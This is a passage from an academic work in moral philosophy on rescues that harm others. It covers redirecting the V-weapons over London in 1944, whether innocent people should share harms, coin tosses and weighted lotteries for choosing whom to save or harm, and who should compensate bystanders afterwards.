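Christie could ask what the Lowlanders would have chosen before they knew which country they would live in, but no Lowlander was ever in that position. Ex ante contractualism is appealing because it relies on people's real prospects and real ignorance, as in the case of the children and the vaccine. Imaginary ignorance justifies far more. Someone who might turn out to be any one of three people would want a rescuer to kill one to save the other two, which would abolish the ordinary limit on harming bystanders as well as their exemption. Christie discusses only the side effects of rescues, but if it is arbitrary to consider only a single war,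 he also needs to defend considering only side effects.

McMahan can therefore give a partial answer by appealing to unequal risks. The people in the valley had better prospects at the start of the rescue, but the minimizing rule never improved the Lowlanders' prospects. Christie's two replies are therefore not equally good, though this doesn't show that past prospects can bind anyone. His argument is stronger when people face similar risks, such as neighbours who might each need rescuing from a fire.

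### Moving the bombs away from central London

During the Second World War, British officials had to decide whether to make some people's prospects worse to reduce the total number of deaths. Burri (2014), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, reconstructs the decision from government archives. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-weapons at London. They were falling short of their presumed target, Charing Cross, landing on average in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. The Germans relied on spies to report where the missiles landed, but Britain had turned many of them into double agents.

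Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the Home Defence Executive, proposed that the agents report selected hits to suggest that the missiles were flying too far. The Germans would then shorten their range, and more missiles would land in less built-up areas further south-east. Duncan Sandys, who chaired the committee on defence against the missiles, estimated in a report that moving the average point of impact six miles in that direction would reduce deaths by 1,600 a month. Ministers at first refused. They said it was not for the government to authorize action that would cause heavier casualties in parts of South London, and told the officials to confuse the enemy instead. Their later instructions were less clear, and the officials may have gone ahead with the original plan.

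Nobody could have truthfully told the people south-east of Dulwich that the plan improved their prospects, because they already knew where they lived. A defender of pooling would have to say that they would have agreed to such a policy before the war. Burri rejects this argument with the example of an evil state that threatens to bomb several cities unless another state hands over a hundred of its citizens for execution. Everyone might have had reason to agree beforehand to such a handover, but it would clearly not treat the hundred as equals. The parallel is imperfect, because the state would deliberately deliver its citizens to their killers, whereas the deaths in South London would have been a side effect. Still, the example shows that earlier self-interest is not enough to justify a sacrifice.

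Everyone's prospects don't always have to improve, either. Britain also tried to stop the missiles with fighter aircraft, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons, which raised the risk to people in the countryside. Burri thinks this was fair because it spread a small part of the Londoners' burden among people who remained much safer than the Londoners. Redirecting the missiles was harder to justify because it singled out one area to take most of the attack.

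She nevertheless concludes that redirection could have been permissible because it would have saved so many lives, and Burri (2019), in *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, agrees. The strength of this lesser-evil justification depends on how many deaths the plan would have caused, which Sandys's estimate does not give because the 1,600 is a net saving. If a government must save at least five people for each one it kills, the plan could have caused no more than 400 additional deaths a month in the areas further south-east, while saving 2,000 people elsewhere. If it had caused 1,000 deaths and saved 2,600 people, the net saving would have been the same, but the ratio would have been much too low.

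Burri adds the condition that a government that redirects a threat must work just as hard to stop it as it should have done before redirecting it. Otherwise it is endangering some people partly to spare everyone else further precautions. South Londoners didn't know about the deception, but they suspected something similar and complained that the authorities would have tried far harder if the missiles had been landing on Whitehall. The condition seems just as reasonable for a rescue that puts the risk on the people it is meant to help. If the force in the valley can warn the families beside the ammunition store, it must do so, however much the rescue has improved their prospects.

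## When should innocent people share a harm equally?

The guns and balloons that defended London in 1944 spread a little of the danger over the countryside, which seems fairer than moving most of it to one group of suburbs. A rescuer may have a similar option. The third path at the precipice, for example, would have caused the infant and the bystander equal pain.

The argument for sharing a harm equally assumes that nobody involved is at fault and that nobody has a stronger claim than the others to be spared. Under those assumptions, only an equal division avoids making one person suffer more than another without a reason the rescuer could give her.

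Sometimes innocent people plainly have equal claims to be spared a harm. Suppose a rescuer can free two hostages only by blowing open a door, and she can place the charge so that it hurts one of them badly or both of them moderately. Both need rescuing and neither has done anything wrong, so she could hardly justify making one bear all the harm. The same is true of two bystanders. But the hostages may not benefit equally from the rescue. If it causes 10 units of harm, and spares one hostage 100 units but the other only 4, an equal split of 5 units each would leave the second hostage worse off than if nobody had come. Equal sharing should at least stop where it would leave someone worse off than if they had not been helped.

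### Ten units for one person or five for each of two

Another argument for sharing is that severe harms are disproportionately bad. Losing both eyes is far more than twice as bad as losing one, so it is better for two people to lose one eye each than for one person to lose both. Suppose the badness of a harm equals the square of its size. Then 10 units of harm to one person have a badness of 10² = 100, while 5 units to each of two people have a total badness of 5² + 5² = 50. In general, dividing a harm of size *h* equally among *n* people reduces its total badness from *h*² to *h*²/*n*.

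This can change the answer even for someone who cares only about the total. At the precipice, the infant's ten days of pain count as 100, the bystander's nine as 81, and six days each as 72 in total, so the shared path is the least bad even though it causes the most days of pain.

The advantage can disappear if each additional victim brings a fixed cost, such as a trip to hospital or a week off work. With a fixed cost of *c* for each victim, the total badness is

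*n* × *c* + *h*²/*n*

For a harm of 10 units, this gives the following totals.

| Fixed cost per victim | One victim | Two victims | Three victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 120 | 90 | 93 |
| 60 | 160 | 170 | 213 |

If the fixed burden *c* is 20, it is best to stop at two victims, and if it is 60, it is best not to divide the harm at all. Splitting a harm between two people is better only if *c* is less than *h*²/2. That limit is 50 for a harm of 10 units but only 8 for a harm of 4 units, so small harms are often not worth dividing. For instance, two people with hairline fractures may each be in plaster for almost as long as one person with a bad break.

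The square is only an illustration, and some harms follow the opposite pattern. The first noise that wakes someone at three in the morning does most of the damage, and a second adds little, so it is better to disturb one person twice than two people once each. The argument from severity therefore supports sharing only some harms, and it doesn't show that sharing is fair in itself.

### People who endanger others through no fault of their own

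Philosophers have discussed sharing mostly in connection with innocent threats, such as the woman falling down the well. Suppose she will land on the man at the bottom and cause him 10 units of harm. He can push her aside, which will cause her 10 units instead, or partly break her fall, which will cause each of them 5. Under Øverland's "asymmetrical fair share procedure", set out in *Dividing Harm*, someone who innocently endangers another person must take a fair share of the harm if it can be divided, and a fair share of the risk if it can't. The procedure is asymmetrical because a bystander would not have to take as much. Øverland thinks that contributing to a danger, even without fault, increases what a person must bear and how much force others may use against her.

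He later made a similar claim about people who give rise to a cost by their presence or movements. In his view, the constraint against harming them is weaker than the one against harming bystanders, and they too have a duty to bear some of the cost. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, describes a hiker who threatens nobody but is in the way on a narrow, wobbly bridge that someone has to cross to escape from a murderer. McMahan also discusses what Øverland calls a moral obstacle, such as a person standing behind a murderer. She doesn't physically prevent anyone from shooting him, but her presence is a moral reason not to, because the bullet would hit her too.

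If moral obstacles owe a share of the harm, then so do many of the people this debate calls bystanders. Black, for example, makes it harder for Defender to save Smith just by standing where her shot may hit him. But he makes it harder only because he has a right not to be shot, and it would be strange if having that right meant that he owed it to Smith to bear part of the harm.

McMahan rejects the asymmetry even for the falling woman. He thinks she doesn't have to bear more than an uninvolved person would have to bear to prevent the same harm, and that she has to bear even that much only because it is the lesser evil. If an uninvolved person would have to accept 2 units of harm to spare a stranger 10, McMahan would ask the woman to accept 2, whereas a fair share might be 5.

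Victor Tadros once offered a reason for asking more of an innocent threat. He argued that a person is responsible for what her body does, even when she can't control it, because her body is her. To test this, McMahan imagines a society in which surgeons temporarily remove people's brains while they repair their bodies. A villain is about to kill someone by dropping a brainless body on him. McMahan considers whether he would have to accept more harm to prevent this if the body were his own than if it were a stranger's. He is slightly inclined to say yes, but on reflection he attributes this to squeamishness about being involved in a killing. Tadros has since accepted that it is generally wrong to kill an innocent threat.

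McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, also appeals to the law. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff and the man breaks someone's leg by landing on her, no form of strict liability would make him pay damages. But McMahan thinks the law is too lenient to careful drivers who injure people by accident, and it might be too lenient to the falling man as well, which weakens this evidence. Still, few people would think the man owed her half the cost of her treatment, though he presumably would if landing on her were enough to make him share the harm.

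In *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense*, Ford asks the person in danger to take part of the harm, whereas Øverland asks the innocent threat to. Like Thomson, Ford thinks a person may kill an innocent threat if she will otherwise certainly die. But Ford thinks such cases are rare, because a defender can usually accept some harm or risk that lets both people survive. In one example, two window cleaners, Martin and Roger, are working high on a building when Martin stumbles and grabs Roger, pulling him off balance. Roger could save himself by pushing Martin to his death. Ford thinks that if Roger could instead jump to a ledge below, he might have to, even at the risk of breaking a leg.

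When the threat is not culpable, Ford requires the defender to share the harm until the harm or risk is about the same for both. The more culpable the threat, the less the defender has to accept. She should accept a severe injury to save an innocent man who is falling on her, but she need accept only a negligible harm to save a murderer. Ford does not apply this condition consistently. In Thomson's example of an innocent aggressor, a truck driver tries to run someone down because another person has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The driver is as blameless as the falling man, yet Ford would ask the defender to accept only a broken arm to save him, not a permanent disability.

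McMahan's 2005 paper also allows sharing, but on narrower grounds. In his example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through a freak accident, and it will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up, killing the driver. McMahan thinks she may do so because the driver chose an activity he knew carried a tiny risk to others. He admits that this moral difference between them is slight, but it is enough to determine who should die because the harm "cannot be divided". If the pedestrian could instead save herself by injuring the driver and suffering a nonlethal injury of her own, she might have to do that, particularly if her injury would not be severe.

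The driver is partly responsible for the danger and the pedestrian is not, so their case does not show that innocent people should share harm equally. McMahan contrasts the driver with the falling man and with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, neither of whom he considers liable to any harm. Taken together with his 2018 paper, this means that when two people are equally free of responsibility, most of the harm normally stays with the person it was going to hit instead of being split between them.

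### Spreading a harm without reducing it

In the examples where Ford and McMahan favour sharing, sharing also reduces the total harm. Roger's broken leg replaces Martin's death, and two injuries replace the death of the driver or the pedestrian. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether sharing matters for its own sake. McMahan thinks it doesn't matter enough to justify harming a bystander: "Merely spreading the burden without decreasing it seems impermissible."

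His objection applies to an equal split when two small harms are together as bad as one large one and fairness is the only reason to divide the harm. It doesn't apply when the division reduces 100 units of badness to 50, since that is presumably the significant reduction in harm he requires.

In McMahan's own example, a man who has been beaten is not permitted to break Bystander's arm instead of his own. This example doesn't involve dividing a harm. The man would be giving Bystander a whole broken arm, which counts as Bystander's share only if the earlier beating counts as the man's share. Someone could agree that he may not do this and still think that people should split a harm when they can.

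McMahan was also more open to spreading harm in 1994, when he wrote in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* that it might "perhaps" be permissible to redirect a threat if this spread the harm more widely, so that each person suffered less and the total didn't rise. The two statements are compatible, since breaking Bystander's arm creates a new harm instead of redirecting an existing one. But if redirection can be permissible for this reason, spreading harm has some value even when it doesn't reduce the total.

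### Is the harm already heading for someone?

The objection to merely spreading a burden seems to assume that someone already has the burden. Suppose that a boiler is about to explode and kill Nora and Tom, who can't get away. A passer-by can prevent the explosion by letting out scalding water. One valve would burn Nora and another would burn Tom, while opening both halfway would give each of them a burn half as bad. The water isn't heading for either of them until the passer-by chooses a valve, so neither already has a burden for her to spread. She should surely open both halfway.

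Now suppose Nora's valve has already jammed open. The water is heading for her, and letting it out has saved both her and Tom. The passer-by can still send half of it to Tom. The presumption against shifting harm counts against this, because the passer-by would be burning a man who was about to escape unhurt. Yet sharing the harm seems fair, since both of them needed the water to be let out, and it was an accident that Nora's valve jammed rather than Tom's.

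Finally, suppose both valves are closed but the explosion would kill only Nora. The water is no more heading for her than for Tom, just as when they were both in danger, but giving Tom half the burn is much harder to defend. If the only question were whether the harm already had a victim, the passer-by should open both valves halfway here too.

The dispute therefore depends less on whom the harm is heading towards than on who needs the act that causes it. The harm's direction matters most when the act does nothing for the second person. If scalding water were running towards Nora and had saved nobody, McMahan's objection would apply to sending half of it to Tom.

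### Can a beneficiary and a bystander be equally placed?

Someone who favors equal shares could use Christie's point about bad luck to reply that Tom and Nora still have equal claims when only Nora is in danger. They could argue that Nora did nothing to deserve being near a dangerous boiler, so she shouldn't have to suffer the burn as well.

The reply depends on what the passer-by should make equal. Suppose death would be 100 units of harm for Nora and the whole burn would be 10.

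| | Harm each ends up with | Change compared with no rescue |
|---|---|---|
| All the water goes to Nora | Nora 10, Tom 0 | Nora 90 better off, Tom unchanged |
| Each gets half | Nora 5, Tom 5 | Nora 95 better off, Tom 5 worse off |
| All the water goes to Tom | Nora 0, Tom 10 | Nora 100 better off, Tom 10 worse off |

If the passer-by should equalize the harm people end up with, she should give Nora and Tom half the burn each. But if she should make the effects of her own act as equal as possible, she should burn only Nora. The rescue's effects on Nora and Tom then differ by 90 units, compared with 100 if they share the burn. So an appeal to equality doesn't by itself favour sharing the side effect equally.

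The effects of the act seem the better measure here, because the passer-by has to justify what she does to Tom, who was safe until she arrived. An institution responsible for everybody's welfare might reasonably pay more attention to how people end up, but it would still matter how it made them equal. Marshall, in *Bringing About Equality*, observes that people sometimes ought to do something for the sake of equality even though it would be wrong to force them. For example, someone may think that people have an egalitarian duty to do productive work but that the state may not conscript them into particular jobs. But Marshall thinks the state may tax the rich to reduce inequality, even if it is unclear whether they ought to give up their wealth voluntarily. Burning Tom is more like conscription than taxation. He might be right to offer to take half the burn, but it wouldn't follow that the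 passer-by may burn him without asking.

Tom's position would be closer to Nora's if they took turns working beside the boiler and it failed during her shift. They would then have a reason to pool their risks that two strangers with very different chances of needing rescue don't have.

Even a stranger might have to take a smaller share if severe burns are disproportionately bad. Suppose again that badness grows with the square of the harm, and that a helper may harm a bystander only if this spares someone else at least *r* times as much badness. Moving *x* of Nora's 10 units to Tom reduces the badness of her burn from 100 to (10 − *x*)² and gives him a burn with a badness of *x*². The passer-by may do this only if

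100 − (10 − *x*)² ≥ *r* × *x*²

which means that *x* can be at most 20/(*r* + 1). With the five-to-one ratio that McMahan infers from the trolley case, Tom could take up to about 3.3 units. An equal split would spare Nora 75 units of badness and give Tom 25, so it would be permissible only if the required ratio were three to one or lower. That is possible, since the five-to-one ratio comes from cases of killing.

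Fixed harms, which a person suffers however small their share, matter more here than they do between two people who both need rescuing. Nora will be burned anyway, but Tom will need a doctor only if the passer-by involves him. At a ratio of five to one, a fixed harm of just 4 units of badness would rule out giving him any share. Sharing with a bystander is therefore easiest to justify for harms such as delay or mild discomfort, which a helper can divide finely without adding a fixed harm for each person.

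## What is fair when the harm cannot be divided?

Suppose the passer-by at the boiler can open only one valve, and only all the way. If she does nothing, the explosion will kill both Nora and Tom. Opening a valve will save them, but one of them will take the whole burn. They have equal claims to escape it, and most people would think it fair to toss a coin. It isn't obvious why, because a toss still leaves one of them with the whole burn and the other with none.

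### Why a chance might stand in for a share

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice. In his theory, a person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. A sick person may have a claim to a doctor's attention, but someone who needs an onion for dinner usually has no claim to a stranger's. Fairness requires that people's claims "be satisfied in proportion to their strength", so equal claims should be satisfied equally.

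Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this theory, fairness depends only on how people fare compared with one another. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally needy patients would be perfectly fair if she gave it to neither. She shouldn't do that, because a patient she could have saved would die, but giving it to either patient is somewhat unfair to the other. A coin toss reduces the unfairness by giving both patients the same chance, but doesn't remove it, because the outcome is still unequal. Likewise, the passer-by could treat Nora and Tom perfectly equally by letting both die. Burning one is plainly better, and a coin toss is the fairest way to choose which one.

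Economists often value a risky option by averaging the values of its possible results, and John Harsanyi used this method to defend utilitarianism. If burning Nora is as bad as burning Tom, then tossing a coin to choose between them has the same expected value as deciding to burn Tom. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss can still be better because it is fairer. A utilitarian could reply that being burned after losing a fair toss is less bad than being burned without having had a chance to escape. But that reply concedes Diamond's point that it matters how the passer-by chooses.

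Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone ever has a duty to hold a lottery. A chance of getting a kidney is not part of a kidney. Suppose a rescuer who can save only one of two people will either toss a coin or save the person whose name she wrote down earlier. Someone who doesn't know which name she wrote has no reason to pay for the toss instead, so the chance doesn't seem to be an extra good that the coin provides. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't depend on the chance being an extra good, because giving people the same chance treats them equally whether or not the loser is better off for having had it.

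Henning's other argument is harder to answer. If the point of a lottery is to keep out favouritism, a rescuer could do equally well by saving whoever has the next birthday, or by picking someone for no reason. A prejudiced rescuer will probably go wrong earlier anyway, when she judges whether the claims are equal. A helper is particularly at risk of this because she is acting for one of the people involved. She may toss a fair coin after persuading herself too easily that a bystander's claim is no stronger than that of the person she came to save. Between Nora and Tom, however, tossing a coin has no drawback, and it gives the passer-by something better to tell the loser than that she just happened to pick him.

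### Five people against one

Tossing a coin is harder to defend when one side has more people. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* describes the main example from Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), in which David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that a rescuer must save the five.

In *What Would Taurek Do?*, Doggett (2014) distinguishes three of Taurek's arguments that a rescuer is not required to save the five. First, a rescuer who knew and liked David could permissibly save him, which Taurek thought would be impermissible if there were a requirement to save the five. Second, David could permissibly save himself, and if he may care that much about his own survival, so may a stranger. The third and most notorious argument is that it is no better for the five to survive than for David to.

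Taurek said that he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and that he would do the same with fifty people against one. Many philosophers have taken him to mean that every rescuer must toss a coin, but Doggett argues that he was only reporting what he would do. On this reading, a rescuer may save either group without tossing a coin, as long as she doesn't choose for an insulting reason, such as that one person is richer.

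In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) points out that the second argument assumes a third party ought to do what the person in danger ought to do. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another's arm. Taurek thought the second stranger may save his own arm, and inferred that the rescuer need not save the life. But if he may, it is surely because the arm is his, and the rescuer has no such stake. The first argument has a similar weakness, since a duty to save the five might give way to friendship yet still bind a rescuer who is a stranger to everyone involved. Parfit replied to the third argument that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

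The main alternatives to a coin toss are a majority rule, which saves the larger group, and a weighted lottery, which gives the larger group a better chance. If the five get the drug with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

| | Chance of survival for each of the five | David's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 1 |
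| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

A single coin toss between five people and one results in either one death or five, and three is the average over many such cases. A weighted lottery gives each side a chance of being saved in proportion to its numbers. With *n* people against one, the expected number of deaths is then 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which stays below two however large the group is. With fifty people against one, a coin toss results in 25.5 expected deaths.

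One way to hold the weighted lottery is to draw one of the six names at random and save everyone in that person's group. *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* argues that such lotteries survive the main objections to them. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) objects that rescuers should distribute rescue itself, not the chance of it, and that giving the single person a chance isn't the only way to respect him. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that they fail to treat each person with equal respect. David might well agree, since he needs the drug as much as anyone but has only a fifth of the others' chance of getting it. A defender could answer that his name is as likely to be drawn as anyone else's, and that the five do better only because they can all be saved together.

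Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, thinks that a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing, because the greater good of saving them outweighs the unfairness. This seems right, because it explains why David has a complaint without requiring the rescuer to accept two more expected deaths to avoid it. The same arithmetic applies if the side effects of helping will kill either one bystander or five, and the case for the majority rule is then at least as strong, as Foot's tram case suggests.

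### A falling man who needs his victim

Broome's theory can also apply when two people endanger each other. Burri (2015), in *The toss-up between a profiting, innocent threat and his victim*, changes the well case so that a man called Bob is falling towards a woman at the bottom. If she does nothing, her body will break his fall, saving him but killing her. She can save herself only by destroying him with a ray gun. Burri thinks both sides in the dispute over whether she may shoot overlook how alike she and Bob are. Neither is to blame, and each can survive only if the other dies.

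Burri accepts that Bob keeps his rights, because he can't control his fall. But if he could steer, he would have to accept serious harm to avoid crushing the woman. She has to respect Bob's rights partly because he is the kind of being who would have to respect hers. Burri therefore thinks it would be unjust if she were not allowed to impose on him the harm he would have a duty to accept if he could steer. Burri compares this to a parent who makes a boy share his sweets because his sister would have to share hers, but then forbids him to take his share of hers when she can't reach them.

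On Burri's view, Bob would have to accept at most an equal share of the harm, because he would be inflicting it on himself, and morality can't require an innocent person to treat himself as less important than others. He might be entitled to slightly better odds than the woman, since he would only be letting his body hit her. But he loses that advantage because he benefits from her being there. He would certainly die without her, while she would be safe if he weren't there. Their claims are therefore equally strong. Since they could share the harm equally only if both died, Burri concludes that the woman should toss a coin.

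Two variations test the argument. In the first, padding at the bottom would save Bob anyway, so he doesn't need the woman, and Burri thinks she should give him slightly better than even odds if she can. In the second, a spear falling ahead of Bob will kill her unless she destroys it, while Bob himself would land harmlessly. She can destroy the spear only by destroying him too. Bob is then no different from a bystander, so Burri thinks it would be wrong even to toss a coin.

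Some philosophers think the woman may put her own life first. Burri replies with an example in which two hikers meet a hungry bear. Each may run as fast as he can, even though the bear will eat the slower one. But neither may stab the other to slow him down. People may favour themselves, but not by inflicting harm that the other person has no duty to accept.

The most doubtful step is the inference from what Bob would have to do if he could steer to what the woman may do to him when he can't. McMahan would reject it because he would ask a falling person to bear no more than an uninvolved one. The spear case also doesn't settle who should bear the side effects of a rescue. Killing Bob to save one life exceeds the usual limit on harming bystanders, so a coin toss would be wrong whoever benefited.

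### Should a bystander be exempt or only have better odds?

In McMahan's simplest case the harm is within the limit. Defender can save Victim's limb by breaking either Victim's arm or Bystander's. If their claims to escape are equal, Defender should toss a coin. If Bystander's claim is stronger, Defender could hold a lottery that favours Bystander rather than exempt her, because Broome thinks that weaker claims must get some satisfaction too. If Victim's claim is *w* times as strong as Bystander's, odds in proportion to their claims would give Bystander a 1/(1 + *w*) chance of escaping. That is about 53 percent if *w* is 0.9, and 83 percent if it is 0.2, the weight implied by the five-to-one ratio.

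Brad Hooker objects to such lotteries with the case of a medicine that one person needs to save his life and another needs to save her little finger. It seems absurd to give her even one chance in a thousand. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require giving her a chance, because it compares two kinds of unfairness. Giving the medicine to the person with the stronger claim deprives the other person of a chance, but a lottery risks satisfying the weaker claim. When the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, Broome thinks that losing a 49 percent chance is the greater unfairness, so a lottery is better. When the ratio is 90 to 10, Piller thinks that the stronger claim should be satisfied without a lottery. If *w* is 0.2, the ratio is 83 to 17, which is closer to the second case, so Bystander should probably be exempt.

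This is awkward for anyone who thinks that being a beneficiary matters only slightly, as a tie-breaker. In one of Kamm's examples, a rescuer can save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) defend tossing a coin, because it would be disrespectful to make someone give up a 50 percent chance of living for the sake of a sore throat. The analogy isn't exact, since Bystander's extra claim is her own, not a third person's. But if her claim were only slightly stronger than Victim's, it would be hard to justify taking away his whole chance of escaping, so the difference has to be substantial to exempt her.

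What is fair also depends on what the claims are to. Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves this open. If Victim and Bystander each have a claim to end up with an unbroken arm, their claims look equal. If the relevant claim is not to be made worse off for someone else's sake, only Bystander has one, because Victim is better off with a broken arm than without the rescue. Victim then doesn't have even a weaker claim for a lottery to satisfy.

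### Choosing whom to harm and choosing whom to save

A lottery over whom to save improves everyone's prospects. If a rescuer tosses a coin between two drowning strangers, each one's chance of survival rises from zero to 50 percent. But if Defender tosses a coin between Victim and Bystander, Bystander's chance of keeping her arm unbroken falls from 100 percent to 50. Defender will also injure Bystander if she loses, whereas the rescuer only fails to help the losing swimmer. And Defender will have to justify the injury after the toss, when it can still be avoided. Telling Bystander that she had a fair chance before the toss is the kind of justification that fails Frick's test.

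However, a lottery over whom to harm is not always objectionable. Suppose the passer-by at the switch can save the five by sending the trolley onto either of two side tracks, with one workman on each. Both workmen were safe before she arrived, and neither gains anything from the rescue. If she is going to kill one of them, tossing a coin is surely fairer than killing the one she likes less.

The difference is that she cannot save the five without killing a workman. Saving five lives justifies killing either workman, and the coin only decides which. A coin toss could not justify killing a workman if the trolley could go down an empty track. Similarly, if McMahan is right that Defender may not break Bystander's arm when breaking Victim's would do, Defender has no reason to toss a coin. The coin toss that Eggert suggests in her second cliff case also presupposes that the two claims are equal.

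Giving Bystander better odds doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the lottery gives her only a 1 percent chance of a broken arm. Then it lowers Victim's risk of the same injury by only 1 percentage point. Whatever the odds, the lottery adds as much risk to Bystander as it removes from Victim. If harming a bystander for someone else's sake requires preventing a much greater harm, and the same ratio applies to risks, then no lottery between equal harms can meet the requirement.

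A weighted lottery makes more sense when both people need the rescue but one needs it slightly more. Suppose firefighters can save two houses only by cutting a firebreak through one of the owners' gardens. Without the firebreak, the fire would certainly destroy the first house and have a 90 percent chance of destroying the second. The second owner has a slightly stronger claim to keep her garden, but she is hardly a bystander, since she needs the firebreak too. A lottery that slightly favours her seems fairer than automatically digging up her neighbour's garden.

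## Who should pay afterwards?

With compensation, the person who suffers a harm need not bear its whole cost. The firefighters can dig up only one garden, but if the neighbour whose house they also saved pays for half the replanting, it matters much less which garden they choose.

### From the wrongdoer to the person helped

In the broken-arm case, McMahan thinks Villain should pay first. The table shows who bears the cost if he does and if he doesn't.

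| | Villain pays | Villain does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defender broke Victim's arm | Victim recovers the cost | Victim bears the cost |
| Defender broke Bystander's arm | Bystander recovers the cost | Defender owes Bystander, and Victim may have to pay for her |

If Victim, the person Defender was helping, pays for Bystander's treatment and lost wages, Bystander still has the pain, but Victim bears most of the harm.

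In *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) defends a similar order for self-defence. Suppose a woman can stop a murderer only by throwing a grenade that will also injure a bystander. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer should pay first, because he culpably created the situation in which throwing the grenade was permissible. If he has no money, the duty passes to the woman, who would normally have to pay because she caused the injury and gained from it. The duty also passes to her if he has the money but refuses to pay, since what she did to the bystander is the same either way. She can then claim the money back from him.

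Someone who defends another person isn't shifting a harm from herself. Bazargan-Forward says in *Compensation and Necessity in War* (2026) that in this case the person defended should pay, provided that he agreed to the defence. Lisa Hecht also argues in *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) that beneficiaries have a special duty to alleviate the victim's harm.

Bazargan-Forward makes an exception for people who did not want the help. If American and British forces had attacked terrorists in Iraq who might otherwise have struck New York, London or Paris, France would have owed a share of the compensation only if it had wanted the attack. This exception seems right for a country that sincerely objects, but it also benefits one that stays silent because it expects others to act anyway.

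Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, denies that infringing someone's right gives a person a unique duty to compensate them. The usual example supporting such a duty is Joel Feinberg's hiker, who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and survive a blizzard, and seems to owe the owner for the damage. Spafford replies with a case in which a computer glitch sends a man an email, apparently from a woman he knows, giving him permission to do something. He does it, and it causes her a great loss. He had every reason to trust the email, so it seems unfair that he alone should pay. This is a good objection to making people pay merely because they caused a harm, but a weaker one to making beneficiaries pay, because breaking in saved the hiker's life, while the man may have gained nothing.

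Following Robert Goodin, Bazargan-Forward argues that when the harms are equal, Defender should break Victim's arm rather than Bystander's, even if Victim would compensate Bystander afterwards. Even if the money would leave Bystander indifferent between a broken arm with compensation and no broken arm, the choice would be hers to make.

Payment makes more difference when the harms are unequal, as when the choice is between ten units of harm to Victim and one to Bystander. If Victim fully compensates Bystander, he loses about one unit instead of ten, and she ends up roughly where she started. *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred due to public health* makes a similar argument about quarantine. If stopping an epidemic benefits the public more than quarantine harms the people confined, the public can compensate them and still be better off. Compensation doesn't make the quarantine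 voluntary, but it answers the complaint that some people bear losses for everyone else's safety.

### Compensation for someone whose life was saved

A rescue can injure someone and still leave her better off. The usual measure of her loss compares her condition with what it would have been without the harmful act. If a woman loses a leg in a raid that prevents a massacre in which she would have died, then by this measure she has lost nothing.

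In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert argues that she may still have a claim. The right comparison is sometimes with what people ought to have done, and the militia ought to have left her alone. Suppose that death would cause her 100 units of harm and losing a leg would cause 30, and that the rescuers could have used a safer method that would have caused her only 5.

| Comparison | Her loss | Who would owe it |
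|---|---|---|
| No raid | None, as she is 70 units better off | Nobody |
| The militia leaves her alone | 30 | The militia |
| The rescuers use the safer method | 25 | The rescuers, if they had a duty to use it |

The third comparison extends Eggert's idea to a careless or selfish rescue. For instance, the passer-by in Bowen's waterfall case should be liable for the paralysis if he causes it to save his own finger. If the rescuers had no better method, they acted as they should have, and the militia owes the compensation. Eggert likewise argues that the duty to compensate need not fall on those who caused the harm.

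McMahan can accept most of this, since he also thinks Villain owes Victim for the broken arm. Eggert's comparison helps explain why. If Villain owed less because Victim would otherwise have lost a limb, then the worse his original threat was, the less he would owe for injuries caused by a rescue.

The comparison gives no such result when nobody did wrong. If rescuers carefully pull a woman out of a flood and unavoidably break her leg, nobody ought to have done anything differently. She may need help with her medical bills, but her claim to it would have to rest on something else, such as a duty to share bad luck. Eggert claims only that her comparison is sometimes the right one. That caution seems wise, because McMahan doubts that any general formula could identify the right comparison even for judging whether a harm is proportionate.

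### Does paying make a harm easier to justify?

Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that future compensation should count in deciding whether a harm is proportionate. Suppose the only way to save two people from a broken arm each has the side effect of breaking a bystander's arm. Saving them presumably doesn't justify breaking hers. But if she will receive $200,000 afterwards, her remaining harm may be small enough to be proportionate.

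The five-to-one ratio that McMahan infers from the trolley case can illustrate the calculation. If a broken arm is 10 units of harm, preventing two broken arms prevents 20 units, which would justify inflicting 4. Compensation would have to make good at least 6 of the bystander's 10 units. In general, if a harm of size *h* prevents harm of size *b*, and the required ratio is *r*, the compensation *c* must satisfy

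*h* − *c* ≥ 0 and *h* − *c* ≤ *b*/*r*

Bazargan-Forward adds that *c* can never cancel the harm completely, however generous the payment, because the bystander did not choose the exchange. The calculation would still permit rich people to injure bystanders in cases where poor people could not. That is uncomfortable, though the rich person's victim would end up better off than the poor person's.

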